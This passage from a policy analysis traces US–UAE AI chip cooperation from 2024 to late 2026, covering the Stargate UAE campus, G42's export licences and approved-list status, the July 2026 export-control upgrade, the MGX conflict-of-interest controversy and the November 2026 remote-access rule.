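Two weeks after the visit, the Emirati ambassador in Washington gave more detail in Al Otaiba (2025), *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The first gigawatt would be Stargate UAE, a project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Emirati organisations that acquired controlled American technology would have to follow the "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity rules with regular audits,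 outside checks and oversight by both governments.

None of the official announcements in May 2025 specified a number of chips. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, had reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but it noted that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention greater access. The unpublished text probably contains some promise on chips, because in March 2026 the State Department described "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips" as one of the American commitments in the agreement, provided the UAE could show it was complying with the security terms. The United States had made no such commitment in September 2024.

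### The 2024 and 2025 texts compared

| | AI statement, September 2024 | Official announcements, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safe and trustworthy AI, through cooperation in eight areas | Data centres in both countries and American "dominance in AI" |
| Numbers | None | A 5-gigawatt campus, with 1 gigawatt first, and US data centres at least as large |
| Safeguards | Protection of "advanced technologies" | Measures against diversion, customer checks and limits on who may sell the computing power |
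| Human rights | A promise to promote AI that safeguards them | Not mentioned |
| Clean energy | New clean power for AI, building on an existing programme | Nuclear, solar and gas power |
| Follow-up | A memorandum and a High-Level Mechanism, without a deadline | A working group within 30 days |

The change of purpose explains most of the other differences. Sullivan and Tahnoon had set out principles for AI in general, which covered bias research and training for officials. The May 2025 announcements are about a construction project and the conditions for supplying it, so they needed figures and more specific safeguards.

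The 2024 promise on human rights was weak because nobody was responsible for checking it, but its absence in 2025 is still a loss. The campus is meant to serve customers across much of the world from a country with a record of covert surveillance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the Gulf partnerships could spread democratic values if the partners built transparency and accountability into the infrastructure. It found "significant gaps" in the partnerships' governance and oversight. The unpublished agreement may cover these subjects, but neither government chose to publicise that.

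The clean energy goal remained, but in a weaker form. According to the Commerce Department's release, the campus will use its mix of power sources "to minimize carbon emissions", although one of them is a fossil fuel. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Like the 2024 texts, the announcements do not name China as the danger. Reuters later reported that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, but the announcements contain no such promise.

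### From 160 megawatts to 5 gigawatts

Before the Trump visit, Microsoft had the largest known plan for American chips in the UAE. Its three sites were to have capacities of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts, and the CSIS researchers' estimates for them total 80,000 to 90,000 H100 chips. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would be more than six times the combined capacity of those sites, and the full campus would be about 31 times.

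The number of chips the campus could power depends on the model. At the rate CSIS used, 5 gigawatts would power between 2.5 and 2.8 million H100s, but the builders will install newer models. Nvidia's GB300 uses more power than an H100 and does far more work. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which implies about 1.75 million for the whole campus. Each megawatt would run fewer chips but provide much more computing power, so the increase in computing power over Microsoft's plan is proportionally larger than the increase in megawatts.

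In a paper that advised caution, CSIS reported that G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement. Four months later, the US government endorsed a campus well within that range.

### Licences for the chips

The chips arrived much more slowly than the announcements implied. According to Microsoft (2025), *Microsoft’s $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*, the company was the first to get export licences for the UAE from the Trump administration, in September 2025. The licences allowed it to ship Nvidia GB300s with the computing power of 60,400 older A100 chips. It had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s under its Biden-era licences.

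The A100 is slower than the H100, so Microsoft had well under a quarter of the computing power under Biden that it had described to CSIS in its plan. Even together, the two sets of licences fell short of that plan. Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42.

In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported licences for Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars. The buyers were American companies, including Oracle, with projects in the UAE. Bloomberg's sources described the licences as a first step in carrying out the May agreement.

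G42 had to wait until 19 November, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. The article also quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as promising to "match in the US" whatever the company built in the UAE.

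The approval was a modest breakthrough for G42. The company had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security, and press reports had mentioned 500,000 a year for the country. Just Security attributes the delay to security concerns within the US government and to the Commerce Department's pressure on the UAE to deliver its promised investments. It also notes that Tahnoon had earlier paid $500 million for a stake in a cryptocurrency business that the Trump family had started with relatives of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The order of events does not establish that the purchase influenced the decision.

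### Pax Silica and the working group

On 14 January 2026 the UAE signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals to computing power. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel, all close American allies, among the other participants. Nothing in it indicates that membership gave the UAE easier access to chips.

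The Emirati foreign ministry had said that the two governments would establish the AI Acceleration Partnership's working group within 30 days, or by mid-June 2025. The group held its first interagency meeting in Washington on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the agreement. The chairs were Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the Emirati investment minister. The State Department's press release, reprinted by UAE Preferred, a site that promotes US–UAE economic ties, lists participants from five US departments and the White House science office, as well as Emirati officials and companies.

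Much of their discussion would have suited the High-Level Mechanism that Sullivan and Tahnoon had promised. The group is supposed to align the two countries' export controls and investment screening, and the participants discussed ways "to improve licensing predictability". The Emirati side wanted closer alignment with American standards while "preserving the UAE’s sovereign decision-making", much as the AI statement had recognised each country's right to its own AI strategy.

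The working group covers the parts of the 2024 plan that concern chips and investment. Unlike the High-Level Mechanism, it has named chairs and a written agreement to implement. The press release does not mention bias research, human rights or the other broader aims of 2024, and it does not present the group as a continuation of the earlier plan. Economic officials run the group instead of national security advisers. Company participation is awkward because the group's tasks include monitoring safeguards that G42 has to follow. At the meeting, the American side praised G42's Regulated Technology Environment, by then in operation, as a "gold-standard framework".

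### How much of the campus exists

In May 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE. He must have meant the first batch under the new partnership, because Microsoft had been installing such chips there for years. Just Security reports that the batch went to G42 and that nobody disclosed its size.

The United States and Israel were at war with Iran from February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

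The same report, based on six unnamed sources, describes a plan to turn the single campus into a network of data centres around the country, some of them underground. The first phase would continue with added protection against air attack. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned", but that the details were under continuous review. A network would be harder to destroy, but inspectors counting servers would have to visit more sites.

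Construction of the first phase began in 2025, and Just Security found satellite evidence that it continued during the war. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "expected to operate in 2026". IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press-wire item of 17 November, says they are "supposed to be live this year". Neither G42 nor its partners appear to have announced an opening. The 200 megawatts would exceed the capacity of Microsoft's three sites combined, but they are 4 percent of the campus the two presidents unveiled. The chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill about half of this first 200 megawatts.

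## The July 2026 export rule and the dispute over safeguards

In October 2024, Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they wanted a clear way out of Country Group D:4, the US list of countries that raise missile concerns. On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, the chemical and biological list, and put it in the favoured group A:5 alongside South Korea, India and European allies.

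The 2023 chip controls exempt countries in A:5, so the move alone would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and waived it for certain recipients.

### The new status

Outside AI, the upgrade means an American manufacturer can now take a drone to an Emirati defence fair under the exception for temporary exports. Americans also face fewer restrictions on helping with Emirati missile and drone programmes. Exporters still need authorisation for missile technology, as BIS explains in its Federal Register notice, but they can use more of the standing exceptions.

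One of these exceptions is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It lets exporters ship some military items, satellites and advanced industrial equipment to A:5 countries without individual licences, as long as they meet its conditions and keep records. In the UAE, BIS limits STA to recipients on a new list. Arnold & Porter interprets the upgrade as recognition that the UAE is "a trusted node in the U.S. advanced technology supply chain". That seems too generous, since most Emirati companies are not on the list.

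### The approved list

The same list determines who can receive advanced computing items without a licence. This legal category covers the most capable AI chips and the servers built from them.

| Recipients | Chips and servers without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
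| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors. Any company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The notice gives the Defense and Energy departments no role in these decisions, although both had to vet data centres under the Validated End User programme of 2024.

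The remaining licence requirement formally covers top-tier chips sent anywhere in the world, but since May 2025 BIS has enforced it only for countries in the restrictive groups and for companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. In July 2026 BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE, and it amended the regulation only for a lower tier of chips. BIS could therefore apparently allow unlicensed sales of top-tier chips throughout the UAE by changing its enforcement policy.

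### Three shipments

An American manufacturer delivering a rack of Nvidia servers to Abu Dhabi, for example, has to check the final recipient and every end user against the list.

If G42 is both the recipient and the only user, the manufacturer can ship without a licence until 6 April 2027. If G42 takes delivery for an unlisted company that will use the servers, the exemption does not apply. The separate controls on dangerous uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations apply even to shipments to listed companies.

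The manufacturer needs a licence to sell to e&, the state-owned telecoms company that signed a memorandum with Huawei in 2024. The approval of the Emirati government does not remove this requirement, because e& is a corporation. A sale to Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, also seems to need a licence, because BIS approved the subsidiaries of the eight American companies as a class but did not approve G42's subsidiaries that way.

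If the buyer is Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary, the manufacturer needs no licence and the approval has no end date. Microsoft can also import security equipment for its data centres, such as thermal cameras, under STA, whereas in 2024 it had to wait for a licence.

An Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese company would still need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed in guidance on 31 May that the requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

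BIS expects the July rule to save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. These figures are a poor measure of the rule's importance, because a single approval can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November 2025.

### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 received licence-free access for 270 days. BIS explains in the notice that they will have to apply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The text of the regulation is stricter. Their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would apparently still need BIS to act even if it became a U.S. company.

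BIS does not define "US company", which could refer to where G42 is headquartered, where it is incorporated or who owns it. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Emirati officials indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by US investors.

On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included an American majority shareholder and a new entity in the United States, but G42 had made no final decision, according to TNW's summary of the report, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions. A day earlier Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) ("G42 considers raising billions of dollars"), also citing Bloomberg, had described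 exploratory talks with potential investors. No outlet appears to have reported a deal since.

TNW argues that American ownership is the only structure that would not need renewing. This overstates both the pressure on G42 to sell, since it can apply to keep its approval under its present owners or buy chips under ordinary licences, and the security a sale would bring, since BIS can amend the list at any time. Just Security notes that majority American ownership would give Washington more oversight of the company. But it would not by itself reveal who was renting G42's chips.

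### BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives two main reasons for the upgrade. One is the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which dates from the September 2024 visit. The other is Emirati support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the 2026 war against Iran. In the Federal Register notice, the bureau also praises the UAE's own export controls and its investment in the United States, which the bureau values at more than $1 trillion.

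BIS relies on the May 2025 framework for the chip approvals. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Neither document cites the AI statement of September 2024, even though the notice mentions the defence designation made on the same day.

The war probably explains the timing. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner for almost two years and was still in D:3 and D:4, so the designation alone cannot have been enough. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Wall Street Journal report, Tahnoon bin Zayed and other officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began. They cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

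### Objections about diversion

BIS's reasons mostly concern the UAE's value as an ally, while critics ask whether the country can keep American technology from China. In a letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, points out that the UAE belongs to none of the four international regimes through which countries coordinate export controls. She writes that every other country in A:5 belongs to at least one, and that the UAE has not tried to join.

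BIS responds that the UAE has a working export control system and that an American export control officer stationed there monitors sensitive trade with the local authorities. These safeguards are relevant to smuggling, but BIS published no assessment of G42 or of the risk that Chinese customers would use its chips remotely. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), two House Democrats asked how the UAE had changed its conduct to justify the upgrade. Their question is fair, although they wrongly describe countries in D:3 and D:4 as subject to arms embargoes, which is the criterion for D:5.

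Some Commerce Department staff apparently dissented too. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports, citing three former officials and two other people, that the administration ignored warnings from career staff. Warren's letter also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US agencies had intercepted communications showing that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. If accurate, the report shows that China intended to do this, but not that it succeeded or that G42 helped. Warren goes too far in saying that G42 now has licence-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology", because its approval covers only advanced computing items.

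Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, takes the opposite view and dismissed some of the commentary on the rule as "inaccurate", according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who co-chairs the two countries' AI working group, had told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties with China. TNW reports that he based this on thorough due diligence.

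The most concrete objection concerns the conditions attached to licences, such as the reported ban on access from China in Microsoft's 2024 licence. Just Security argues that when the United States dropped the licence requirement, it also dropped such limits on remote access. It adds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. For chips shipped after July, Washington gave up its most direct tool for limiting remote access, at least until it issued another rule in November.

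### The Common Operating Picture

G42 offered a partial substitute in February 2026, when it announced a framework for controlling the American chips in its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). Helberg told a congressional hearing that month that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's computing clusters in the UAE in breach of US export rules. He called it "unprecedented" and suggested that other members of Pax Silica, the supply chain initiative that the UAE joined in January, might adopt it.

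The system would address remote use, but it is voluntary, and BIS did not make it a condition of G42's place on the approved list. Helberg described it as covering only clusters that G42 owns, not those of the American companies on the list.

The system's value depends on what American officials can see. If they have direct access to usage records and can trace customers to their owners, they could catch a Chinese company renting chips through an intermediary. If they see only summaries that G42 prepares, they are still relying on the company's word. It is unclear from the public descriptions which kind of access they have. The April 2027 deadline gives G42 a strong reason to cooperate, because the officials deciding whether to renew its approval can ask for evidence that the system works. A permanent approval would weaken that incentive.

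### MGX and the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm

Much of the political controversy was caused by one sentence in the notice, in which BIS said it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is not on the approved list, so the shipments would still need licences. BIS remains free to refuse them because the sentence is in its explanation of the rule, not in the regulation itself. But BIS made no similar promise to any other company and did not explain why it made one to MGX.

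MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid in USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold a steady value, here one dollar) issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which ChinaTechNews republished, describes the transaction as a major source of business for the new coin. A stablecoin's issuer usually earns interest on the money that backs it.

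Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and is linked to MGX, bought 49 percent of World Liberty days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, the Trump family's companies received at least $187 million up front from the sale. The family of the envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly received at least $31 million.

Warren called the July decision a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testify before the committee. Kessler told a House committee that month that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to the House Democrats' letter, he did not say whether Lutnick had.

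CNBC noted that nothing in the rule shows that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced it. CNBC's article includes no comment from MGX or World Liberty. Other replies date from February, when the dispute was about Tahnoon's stake and the earlier chip approvals. One, printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was that there were no conflicts of interest and that Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children", though such a trust does not stop the family from profiting.

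Helberg gave a better answer at the February hearing. He rejected the premise that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. This is a reasonable defence of chip sales in general, which the administration has promoted in many countries, but it does not explain the special treatment of MGX. The sequence of payments and favours justifies the hearings that Senate Democrats have requested, though it does not establish that one caused the other.

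### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against using foreign data centres to get around its chip controls, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

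Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. But the passage he quotes from the rule concerns companies headquartered in "countries of concern", and these companies can rent chips anywhere. To stop them from training advanced models on American chips, BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

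The rule should matter in the UAE, because it restores some of the control over remote access that BIS gave up in July. Companies on the July list are still subject to part 744's controls on end uses and end users. If the new requirement is a control of that kind, as Morrison Foerster's description suggests, it applies to G42 and Microsoft as well as unlisted companies. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that rented large amounts of computing power to a Chinese developer would then need licences for its chips, whoever owned it. Smaller customers may fall outside the rule because of the word "significant", and enforcement still depends on operators knowing who their customers are.

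BIS also imposed a new licence requirement on sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Lutnick judged to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The new requirement does not cover the UAE, despite the smuggling reported there in 2025, but unlisted buyers in the UAE already needed licences.

### Data centres within range of Iran

The war with Iran helped the UAE to get chips but made it a riskier place to use them, and the safeguards against diversion do not address that risk. Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain went offline in the Iranian attacks of March 2026 and were still down in July, according to Just Security. That month, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

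The war also threatens the UAE's speed advantage. According to a model by two Just Security contributors, a 100-megawatt data centre took an average of about 22 months to connect there before the war, compared with two years in the United States. They assumed the war would add a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in the United States.

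These are assumptions about a war still in progress, and a lasting peace would improve the figures. Staffing may be harder to fix, because the UAE depends heavily on foreign specialists, who can leave. Only about 15 percent of its AI workforce was educated in the country, according to an estimate cited by Just Security, compared with nearly 70 percent in the United States.
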